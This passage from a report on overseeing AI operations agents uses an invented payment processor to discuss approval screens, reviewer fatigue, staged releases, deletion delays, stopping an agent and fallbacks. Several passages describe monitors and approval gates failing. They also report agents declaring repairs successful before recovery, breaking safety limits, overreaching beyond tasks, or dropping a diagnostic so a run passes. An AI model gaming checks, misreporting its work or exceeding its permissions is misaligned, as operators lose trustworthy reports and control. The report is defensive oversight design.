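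| Approval of a plan | Every step, in order, and the point where going back becomes hard | What usually goes wrong in such work | Remove or reorder steps | Long jobs with time to think, such as upgrading a group of servers |
| Live monitoring | The state of the service beside its expected state | What normal operation looks like | Halt the agent before the next step | Gradual, reversible changes |
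| Review afterwards | Each change and what followed it | What a good decision would have been | Repair the effects and narrow the agent's permissions | Frequent actions that do little harm, such as restarts |

Approval and live monitoring differ most when nobody responds. An unanswered approval request stops the action, whereas a monitored agent carries on until someone intervenes. Sharma and Pursiainen make the same distinction, and would use monitoring for steady operation and predictive maintenance. The processor should require approval for any action that could do serious harm while the engineer is away from the screen.

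People seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Taste probably explains some of that gap, since a developer may reject a plan that is safe but clumsy. The agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved, so the approval gate should compare each command with the approved steps and request new approval for any that differ.

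Live monitoring is difficult because an agent can act faster than a supervisor can react. An agent that sends a command every five seconds will send six in the 30 seconds a supervisor needs to notice a problem and respond. Monitoring works better if the agent moves traffic in steps of 50 payments a second and pauses for a minute after each step. Even then, supervisors cannot stay attentive for long. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must watch for these events instead, and then asked who would notice when the alarm failed.

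Experienced users of coding agents use automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this pattern as active monitoring, which is plausible. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented damage.

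Engineers who review actions afterwards need a good way to choose cases. About two of the processor's 2,000 restarts a month are wrong, and an engineer who checks a random 5% of them will miss both in nine months out of ten. The engineer would do better to check every restart that was followed by a rise in failures or soon followed by the need to restart the same server again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also prioritize cases that triggered a guardrail or in which a reviewer refused an action.

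The same agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. An agent that is confident and wrong won't ask for clarification, but the questions agents do ask are still useful. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### An approval request for a routing change

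Suppose the processor's North site is failing again and the agent wants to move traffic to South. A good request might look like this (every detail is invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve, reject or reduce the change by 03:12. With no answer, traffic stays where it is and the duty manager's phone rings. |
| Instruction and limits | "Restore payments at North." At most 400 payments a second in one change. |
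| Exact change | Move 250 payments a second from North to South, in five steps of 50, one minute apart. |
| Affected systems | Card payments for merchants that use North, South's servers, and the database that both sites share. |
| Evidence | One payment in four at North has failed since 02:52 (monitoring system, 03:06). South has room for 300 a second, reserved until 03:20. Both sites run the same release (deployment system, 03:06). |
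| Not known | Whether the shared database is causing the failures. If it is, the move won't help. |
| Agent's diagnosis | Faulty network equipment at North. |
| Alternatives | Restart North's servers (tried on two, no improvement). Restore the previous release (about 12 minutes). Wait (about 60 failed payments a second). |
| Way back | One command returns the traffic within a minute. Payments that failed at South would stay failed. |

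The engineer can see from this that the main doubt is about the database, and can check it before deciding. The engineer can also choose to reduce the change, since 50 payments a second may be enough to test the diagnosis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in AWS's Bedrock Agents, where a person can either confirm an action or take back control to change the action's values.

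*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of detail helps. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the report.

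| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer harmful approvals, but the benefit of arranging it well is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen performed 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When harm depended on a link across several steps, 7 of 30 requests were approved with each screen.

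A request to take three servers out of service has the same weakness as the auditor's report. It looks harmless if the screen doesn't show that two other agents have already removed six servers.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing the exact action that will run, as recorded by a separate monitor, and checking it again if its values change after the review. Many products show users less than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

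The agent shouldn't write the evidence in its own approval request, because a wrong diagnosis could bias all of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Showing the checker the explanations and the tools' output made it worse at catching overreach. An engineer still needs the agent's diagnosis, but the request should first show measurements taken directly from the monitoring and deployment systems.

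### How many requests a person can review

Reviewing 450 agent operations a day, the figure from Microsoft's network, would take 22.5 hours at three minutes each. Reviewing only 5% of them would take about 68 minutes. At the same rate, reviewing all 2,105 actions that the invented processor's agent takes each month would take about 105 hours, while reviewing only the 100 routing changes would take five hours.

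These averages do not reflect the busy hours. If one incident produces 15 requests at once, a single engineer will need 45 minutes to decide them all, and the information in the last one will probably be out of date by then. The processor should have the agent combine related requests into one plan and call in a second engineer when the queue grows.

Reviewing more operations can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some capacity and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. Under this model, a person with a capacity of 25 requests who reviewed all 450 operations in a day would catch about 28% of the wrong ones. The same person would catch more by reviewing only the riskiest 22, provided that those included more than 28% of the wrong operations.

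In Turan's simulation of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when a reviewer with a capacity of 25 received everything. At the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The model also assumes, optimistically, that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

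### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Medical researchers have studied automation bias for longer than computing researchers have. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled trials of systems that advise clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that the bias affects experts and beginners, both individually and in teams, and that training or instructions don't prevent it.

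Hospitals have also had problems with too many warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined overridden alerts at outpatient clinics and judged about half of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. A hospital with a high rate may need better alerts more than it needs more attentive doctors.

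Anthropic announced the largest recent study of agent approvals in August 2026. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They were working on a practice project, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer in charge of live payments. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making its automatic checker the default in place of manual approval. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

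Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in 1,000 should be refused. In real use, among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This difference is hard to interpret because users weren't assigned to the two modes at random and an AI model graded the harm.

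Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe. He points out that the checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. The checker's miss rate depends heavily on the test, and was 17% on 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic and 81% in the deliberately ambiguous scenarios that Tallam reports. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

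### What approval saves the payment processor

If the processor's agent needed a person's approval to delete storage, and the approver caught 80% of the wrong deletions, the expected monthly loss from deletions would drop from $25,000 to $5,000. The same catch rate for routing changes would reduce their expected monthly loss from $40,000 to $8,000.

That gain shrinks if the approver relies on the agent's summary. Suppose 60% of wrong proposals come from a mistaken diagnosis that the summary repeats. An approver who reads nothing else misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, which is 32% of the total. Fatigue does similar damage. Five deletions a month won't tire anyone, but they may arrive among hundreds of other prompts. An engineer who starts at 80% and tires in the same proportion as Anthropic's testers would end up catching about 24%. (Apart from the testers' rates, the figures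 are invented.)

| Approver | Wrong proposals caught | Monthly loss, deletions | Monthly loss, routing | Chance of a wrong deletion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $25,000 | $40,000 | 6% |
| Fresh, with separate evidence | 80% | $5,000 | $8,000 | 1.2% |
| Reads only the agent's summary | 32% | $17,000 | $27,200 | 4% |
| Tired | 24% | $19,000 | $30,400 | 4.5% |
| Like Anthropic's testers on average | 13.6% | $21,600 | $34,560 | 5% |

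Even with the best of these approvers, the chance of an error that closes the firm is 1.2% per year, 12 times the board's limit of 1 in 1,000. To meet the limit, the approver would have to catch 59 of every 60 wrong deletions. None of the studies above found people close to that reliable, so the processor should keep deletions prohibited.

Human approval is much more worthwhile for routing changes. An approver who catches 80% of errors saves $32,000 a month for about five hours of work, and even one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers saves over $5,000. These savings apply to planned changes. In an emergency, the payments lost while waiting for approval can cost more than the errors it prevents.

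Refusing good proposals also does harm. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, engineers reviewing 100 routing changes a month would refuse about 14 sound ones, while a wrong one would come up only about once in ten months. They would probably refuse fewer, because half the requests in the study were harmful, which must have made the volunteers suspicious. But engineers who see only one wrong proposal in 1,000 may also stop looking for errors.

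The processor can test how attentive its approvers are by planting wrong requests. Bainbridge discusses similar ways of keeping operators alert, but warns that faking automation failures would make operators distrust the automation. To reduce that risk, the processor should tell its engineers that some requests are tests, and have the gate discard those requests even if an engineer approves them. If the engineers caught 24 of 30 planted requests, their true detection rate would plausibly lie between 61% and 92%. The rate might be lower for real requests, because engineers who know about the tests will read more carefully.

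### When a second approver helps

Two approvers who each miss 20% of wrong proposals will both miss 4% if their errors are independent. The expected loss from deletions would then be $1,000 a month.

The benefit of a second approver mostly disappears if both approvers look at the same misleading screen. Suppose 15 of every 100 wrong proposals look correct there because the evidence came from a faulty sensor. The first approver misses those 15, plus 5 more through inattention. The second will catch nearly all of the 5 but none of the 15. Together they catch about 85% instead of 96%, and the expected loss is about $3,800.

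Anthropic's August figures show how little a second check can add. The automatic checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the checker's, so the same commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

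A second approver should therefore use a different source of evidence and decide before seeing the first answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval be the overseer. At the processor, that would exclude a manager whose bonus depends on short outages. Waking two people takes longer than waking one, so the processor should reserve double approval for serious work that can wait, such as widening the agent's permissions.

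### Keeping engineers able to judge and take over

An engineer who only approves an agent's repairs will gradually forget how to make them. Bainbridge described this problem in process plants, where operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and lose both manual skill and working knowledge without practice. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

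Some recent evidence from medicine suggests the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

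Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Training should teach general strategies, because simulators can't cover faults that nobody has imagined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. The processor could have each on-call engineer diagnose one incident a month without the agent and rehearse a routing change by hand every quarter. This practice will make some repairs slower, and managers will be tempted to cancel it when the agent is doing well. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

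Skill isn't enough if the engineer doesn't know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken at 03:00 doesn't get that time, so the approval request has to include as much of that context as possible, and the engineer needs a quick way to ask for more.

### How far findings from coding and medicine apply

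Most of the data on agents comes from programmers, who may see dozens of permission requests a day. Someone who approves routing changes sees far fewer, so fatigue should do less harm than it did among Anthropic's testers. But Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, whereas an engineer can't fully test a routing change until live payments are moving. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the results of cloud operations are easier to check than generated code. That helps with live monitoring and later review, but not with deciding whether to approve a change beforehand.

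The medical findings concern trained professionals making serious decisions, who resemble engineers more than volunteers in an online study do. But a doctor who receives wrong advice can usually examine the patient, while an engineer may depend entirely on monitoring systems damaged by the fault under investigation. Automation bias and approval fatigue will probably occur in cloud operations too, but an operator has to measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes rather than rely on rates from these studies.

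### Whether approval is only a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He also concluded that requiring this oversight makes faulty systems seem safe and shifts the blame for failures to the overseers. The same objection applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which expects overseers to guard against automation bias, even though training doesn't remove it. Green would require organisations to show that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

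Anthropic also argues against requiring approval of every action, because the requirement causes friction without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents and benefits when customers let them run longer, but its argument is sound for restarts. It is much weaker for routing changes, where a single error costs $400,000 and five hours of review a month could prevent most of the expected loss.

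Reducing the number of approval requests won't by itself improve supervision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Some of them set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40% when people decided on every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests.

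The study covered everyday tasks such as email and shopping, and the designs differed in several ways, so the prompts may not explain the gap. But operators can easily make the same mistake by marking every action they are unsure about as "needs approval". The processor should use that category only if it can name the evidence that would lead an engineer to refuse the action. Otherwise, it should allow the action within a cap or prohibit it.

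The processor can then apply Green's test to the requests that remain. It should assume that approval stops only the share of bad requests that its engineers catch when some are planted as a test. If they catch 30%, the expected loss from routing changes is $28,000 a month, not $8,000, and the board should see the higher figure. Reminding the engineers to read more carefully is unlikely to raise the catch rate much. The processor should instead improve the evidence in each request or send fewer requests. If neither raises the rate, it should reduce the amount of traffic the agent may move at once.

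## Limiting damage, undoing changes and stopping an agent

Some wrong commands will get past both the permission checks and the approver. The payment processor therefore needs to limit the harm a wrong command does before someone reverses it, and it needs a way to stop an agent that keeps sending wrong commands.

### One change, released in stages

Suppose the agent finds that slow replies from banks are tying up database connections. It proposes that the checkout service wait three seconds for a reply instead of ten. Checkout runs on 12 servers, which together handle 800 payments a second. The agent doesn't know that one bank, which receives 2% of the payments, usually takes four seconds to answer. (The example and its figures are invented.) If the change reached all 12 servers at once, 960 extra payments would fail in the first minute. A staged release would go like this:

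1. A release program runs the command in a mode that checks it without carrying it out, which engineers call a dry run. This would catch a misspelt setting or a missing permission, but not the slow bank.
2. The program applies the change to one server, which handles about 67 payments a second. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that warned miners of gas.
3. A health check compares that server with the other 11 over the same minute, so that a fault affecting all 12 doesn't count against the change. The server normally fails about 4 of its 4,000 payments a minute. Now it fails 84.
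4. Because the failure rate is above the 1% limit, the program restores the ten-second setting. The change has cost 80 payments instead of 960.

If the check had passed, the program would have moved on to three servers, then six, then all 12, with a new check each time. The program should store the old setting where the agent can't edit it.

A one-minute check misses rare faults. By the rule of three, the program needs about 30,000 payments to have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects one payment in 10,000, and one server takes seven and a half minutes to handle that many. Faults that depend on heavy load can take much longer to appear. Microsoft's gateway, for example, failed 15 hours after a routine step. If a change affects capacity, the processor should keep it on a few servers until a daily peak has passed.

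### Deciding whether a repair has worked

Agents often misjudge when a repair is finished. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which current models tried to repair faults in working applications. The best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often because damage from the original fault remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for instance by correcting the limit on database connections and then raising it past the safe maximum.

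Many other repairs worked at first but didn't survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. Fu and colleagues detected this by keeping traffic running for three minutes after the agent finished, and by restarting the service or triggering the fault again. They used only 20 tasks, 13 of them on one application, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the processor can copy their method. The processor should also withdraw the agent's permission to change a setting once the repair passes these tests.

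The health check has to use measurements that the agent can't alter. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent that must get a failed physics simulation to finish could do so by dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem.

Automatic reversal makes mistakes too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a hypothetical test with 20 harmful network changes and 20 sound ones. If the program reverses 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the sound ones, it catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly reverses 10% of sound ones. In live use, where perhaps one change in 1,000 is harmful, the same program would reverse about 111 sound changes for every harmful one it caught. Some of those sound changes would be repairs, and reversing them would prolong an outage. The processor should therefore measure both rates before it lets the program act alone.

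### What a reversal leaves behind

Restoring the ten-second setting doesn't repair everything, because some customers whose payments failed will have pressed the button again, and the slow bank may have charged them twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The setting change is reversible, while the double charge is compensatable because a refund makes up for most of the harm.

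Some effects of an agent's errors can't be undone. If an agent copies card numbers into a public log, deleting the log doesn't remove them from the computers of people who have already read it. If wages miss the banks' daily deadline, they arrive late even if the payment processor recovers a minute later. If a hospital's records system fails and a patient with a serious infection waits hours for treatment, restoring the system doesn't undo the delay. The operator has to prevent such errors or limit how many people they affect.

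Some changes are harder to reverse than they look. Changing the type of a rented machine can mean destroying it and creating a new one. In a small test with models that are now old, Yang and colleagues found that agents failed more often at this than at changes to a running machine. Several failed while saving the copy needed to restore the old machine. The processor should treat any command that destroys and recreates something as a deletion.

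### Rate limits, deletion delays and separate backups

A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. An agent that sends a command every five seconds could restart all 12 checkout servers within a minute. If the limit is three servers in ten minutes, the other nine can still handle 900 payments a second, so no payments fail for lack of capacity. The limit should count servers rather than commands, because one command can restart a whole group.

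A deletion delay does the same for storage. When the agent deletes a volume, the system makes the data unavailable but keeps it for seven days. Programs that still need it fail, someone notices, and an engineer restores it. In the processor's case, suppose this reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from $5 million to $20,000 if someone notices in time, and that people notice 95% of wrong deletions. (These figures are also invented.) With five deletions a month and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected monthly loss is

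5 × 0.001 × (0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $5,000,000) = $1,345,

compared with $25,000 without the delay.

The chance of an error that closes the firm falls from 6% a year to about 0.3%, which is still three times the board's limit. The remaining risk comes from data that nobody uses within a week. If the processor reconciles some accounts only once a month, it needs a delay of about 35 days. If that raises the share of errors noticed to 99%, the expected loss drops by only about $1,000 a month, but the yearly chance of closure drops to about 0.06%, which the board would accept.

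Storage is cheap enough to make delaying deletions worthwhile. If each deletion covers 20 terabytes at $20 per terabyte a month, a seven-day delay costs about $470 a month and a 35-day delay about $2,300. The longer delay isn't worth the extra money on expected losses alone, but it is for a firm that one error could put out of business. Deleted data still takes up space during the delay, so the agent can't use a delayed deletion to make room on a full disk.

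Delays can also conflict with duties to erase data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and a firm normally has one month to tell them what it has done. Only the seven-day delay fits within that month, not the 35-day one. The processor should use a separate playbook to erase one person's records, and keep a list of completed requests so that it can repeat the erasures after restoring a backup. Other laws may require it to keep payment records for years, which is another reason not to let the agent decide which data is unneeded.

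The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, empty the holding area or delete the encryption keys, since encrypted data can't be read without its key. Backups also need protection from the agent, so they should be kept in a separate account that none of its credentials can open, and the backup system should fetch the data itself. Railway's second set of backups, held at another location, saved PocketOS.

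Even if the processor copies its records to a separate backup every hour, a deletion just before the next copy could destroy the records of 2.9 million payments. Losing these records would do the most harm because they are the newest, and the processor hasn't yet settled many of the payments with the banks. It should write each accepted payment to two separate stores immediately. It should also keep older backups, because if an agent corrupts records without deleting them, the next backup will contain the corrupted versions.

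With these protections, the processor could reconsider its ban on deletions by the agent, but it should keep the ban until it has shown that people notice 99% of the errors. By the rule of three, people would have to notice all of about 300 planted deletions of test data to show this.

### STRATUS, an agent that undoes its own repairs

Researchers have also built systems of agents that can undo their own changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents. One detects a failure, one diagnoses it, one repairs it and one undoes failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never do so at the same time.

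STRATUS gives the system's condition a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights w are positive numbers that the operator chooses, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, STRATUS records the score and the state of the system. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands, testing them with dry runs where it can. If the new score is no higher than the old one, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent uses a list of the changes to reverse them, latest first, and the repair agent tries something else, up to nine times. STRATUS blocks or replaces commands that it can't undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

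So no completed attempt leaves the score higher than at the start, provided the undo agent restores the old state exactly. Chen and colleagues admit that this isn't always possible, particularly when an application has dealt with outside systems. A payment already sent to a bank is one example.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the higher score, but customers are affected while it lasts. At one command every five seconds, 20 commands take 100 seconds, and the processor could lose 80,000 payments in that time.

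In tests with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69%), while the best rival solved 46%. STRATUS solved 2 when limited to a single attempt. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo failed repairs, probably because each failure left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large.

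STRATUS also solved half of ITBench's 18 repair problems, but this result is less impressive than it seems. In eight problems, STRATUS found that it could clear the artificial fault by restarting the failed parts, which wouldn't fix a real misconfiguration.

Stronger models seem to need the undo mechanism less. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of them, the best result in the study, which the paper credits to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added brief, unrelated faults in the background, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. The unrelated faults may have raised the severity score and made STRATUS undo good repairs, though the study doesn't test this. Some of the researchers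 who built the benchmark also built STRATUS, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

There is little evidence from live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for practices such as undoing agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), Narya, an older system that predicts failures and acts to prevent them, has the strongest production record. Narya's 15 months of results are convincing because it could choose only from a narrow set of actions under strict safety conditions. This supports giving agents a short list of playbooks.

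### The October 2025 outage at AWS

Conventional automation also deletes things by mistake. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how a clean-up program removed the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October 2025, in the Northern Virginia region:

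1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted plans that were many versions old, including the one now in use. All the addresses disappeared, and the automation couldn't repair the damage.

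Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other services took until the following afternoon to recover.

Permission checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the clean-up program was allowed to delete old plans. Programs, including agents, should repeat their checks immediately before each change and refuse to delete anything in use. These safeguards would have helped here. If the clean-up had waited an hour and checked again, a newer plan would probably have replaced the old one.

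Health checks made the outage worse. New servers came into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed the checks run by AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. The automation then removed healthy capacity until engineers turned off automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks. A program that automatically reverses changes needs a similar limit.

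During recovery, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work queued that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it kept starting them again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies before they reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Agents might not have done better, since no agent in Clark and colleagues' tests of similar self-sustaining overloads identified both of the interacting causes.

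### Stopping an agent

An agent should be easy to stop and hard to restart. At the processor, the on-call engineer, the duty manager, the head of security and the head of operations should each be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. Only the head of operations, who is the agent's accountable owner, should authorise a restart, and only after someone has explained what went wrong. AWS treated its own automation similarly. It switched the load balancers' function back on once the servers had recovered, but kept the Planner and Enactors off worldwide until it could correct the fault.

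Closing the agent's program isn't enough, because its tokens still work and the jobs it started keep running. The person who stops it should work through these steps:

1. Block all commands from the agent at the program that checks its permissions. This takes seconds. If the agent is only making poor decisions, it can keep its permission to read, so that engineers can still use its diagnosis. If an attacker may control it, block reading too.
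2. Revoke the agent's own tokens, every token derived from them for other agents, any refresh tokens and temporary roles, and any engineer's session it was using. Replace other keys stored on its machine, because the agent may have read them.
3. Cancel the playbooks, scheduled jobs and pull requests that it started, except those that are partway through a change.
4. List the half-finished changes and give each one to a named engineer.
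5. Announce that the fallback is in force.

The block on the agent's commands must also work when the cloud provider's login fails. AWS reports that during the DynamoDB outage, some customers couldn't sign in to its management website, and the service that issues temporary credentials failed twice. A processor that planned to stop its agent through that website might have had to wait more than an hour. The processor should run the block on its own equipment or with another provider, and keep a tested emergency account.

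### Half-finished changes

An agent that stops partway through a job leaves half-finished changes that another agent may not be able to clean up. Sah and colleagues interrupted simulated jobs at different points and measured how often agents recovered, counting only jobs that the agent could complete without an interruption. The table shows results for two recent commercial models on four multi-step jobs.

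| Moment of interruption | Recovered by repeating the command | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

All the recoveries in the middle row came from one job, the release of a new version of a cloud service. A check showed that the new version was already there, so the agent only had to direct traffic to it. In a database job, the check missed some tables because the database's own catalogue didn't list them.

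Lost confirmations are easier to deal with. If each request carries a unique identifier, the receiving service can detect a repeat and ignore it. When every service in the simulation did this, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97% across all 12 jobs.

The services are simulated and the work is a preprint, but an engineer who takes over from a stopped agent faces the same problem. The processor's release program should record each step before starting it and again when it ends. The engineer should compare that record with the live system before repeating or reversing anything.

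### When stopping does more harm

Suppose the agent is moving the payments database to a new machine. It has paused all payments so the copy can catch up, and needs 15 more seconds. An engineer notices that the new machine has an unfamiliar name and is about to press the stop button.

If the agent continues and is right, another 12,000 payments fail, which costs $3,600 at $0.30 each. If the engineer stops it, bringing the old database back takes ten minutes, and 480,000 payments fail at a cost of $144,000. If the agent continues and is wrong, the firm also bears the loss from the error. Stopping is therefore cheaper only if

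probability that the agent is wrong × loss from the error > $140,400.

For an error that costs $400,000, the engineer would have to be at least 35% sure that the agent was wrong. For one that costs $5 million, 3% is enough. (All these figures are invented.)

Nobody can estimate such a probability in 15 seconds, so the processor should decide in advance. It could provide two controls. The normal one stops the agent at the next safe point, such as just before the pause or just after the switch, or after a minute if it hasn't reached one. The emergency control stops the agent immediately if there are signs of an attack, data leaving the firm, or deletions.

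A better remedy is to give the dangerous steps to a playbook, a tested program that handles the pause, the final copy and the switch, and returns to the old database if any step fails. The agent can still prepare the move, and an engineer can stop the agent at any moment without stopping the repair.

### Running without the agent

The fallback, which is how the service runs while the agent is off, should be simple. At the processor, playbooks would keep making the capped restarts under their own identity, engineers would handle everything else, and nobody would make optional changes such as upgrades. If the agent normally handles 40 incidents a month and each would take an engineer 45 minutes, stopping it adds 30 hours of work a month. Engineers could manage that on average, but people will often stop the agent during a major incident, when one engineer is already busy, so the processor needs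 a second engineer on call who can start within minutes.

A hospital whose agent might make patients' records unavailable also needs a fallback on the wards. Staff need recent printed lists of patients, medicines and allergies, and someone has to enter the paper notes into the system once it is working again.

The processor should rehearse stopping the agent once a quarter, sometimes at night and at least once a year with the provider's login blocked. It should measure how long the agent's commands keep getting through after someone decides to stop it, and how long an engineer takes to repair a planted fault without the agent's help. Engineers who are out of practice will be slow, and the processor should find that out before a real outage.

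The processor should also leave the agent off for one full working day each year. If the service can't run without the agent that day, engineers will hesitate to stop the agent when they should. In that case, the processor should add staff or playbooks before giving the agent more authority.

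## Recording, investigating and reporting what an agent did

Once engineers have stopped an agent and restored the service, someone has to find out what went wrong, correct it, and tell regulators and customers. That work depends on records the operator started keeping before the failure.

Suppose the payment processor's agent gets approval to move 250 payments a second from North to South in five steps. South already handles 275 a second, and the monitoring system reports room for 300 more. That figure is wrong because it counts servers that a patching agent has switched off, and South can really handle only 400 in total. The third step overloads it. Customers' repeated attempts then tie up the database that all the sites share, and every payment fails from 03:15 to 06:15 on a Tuesday. (This outage and its details are invented.)

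### What a record must hold

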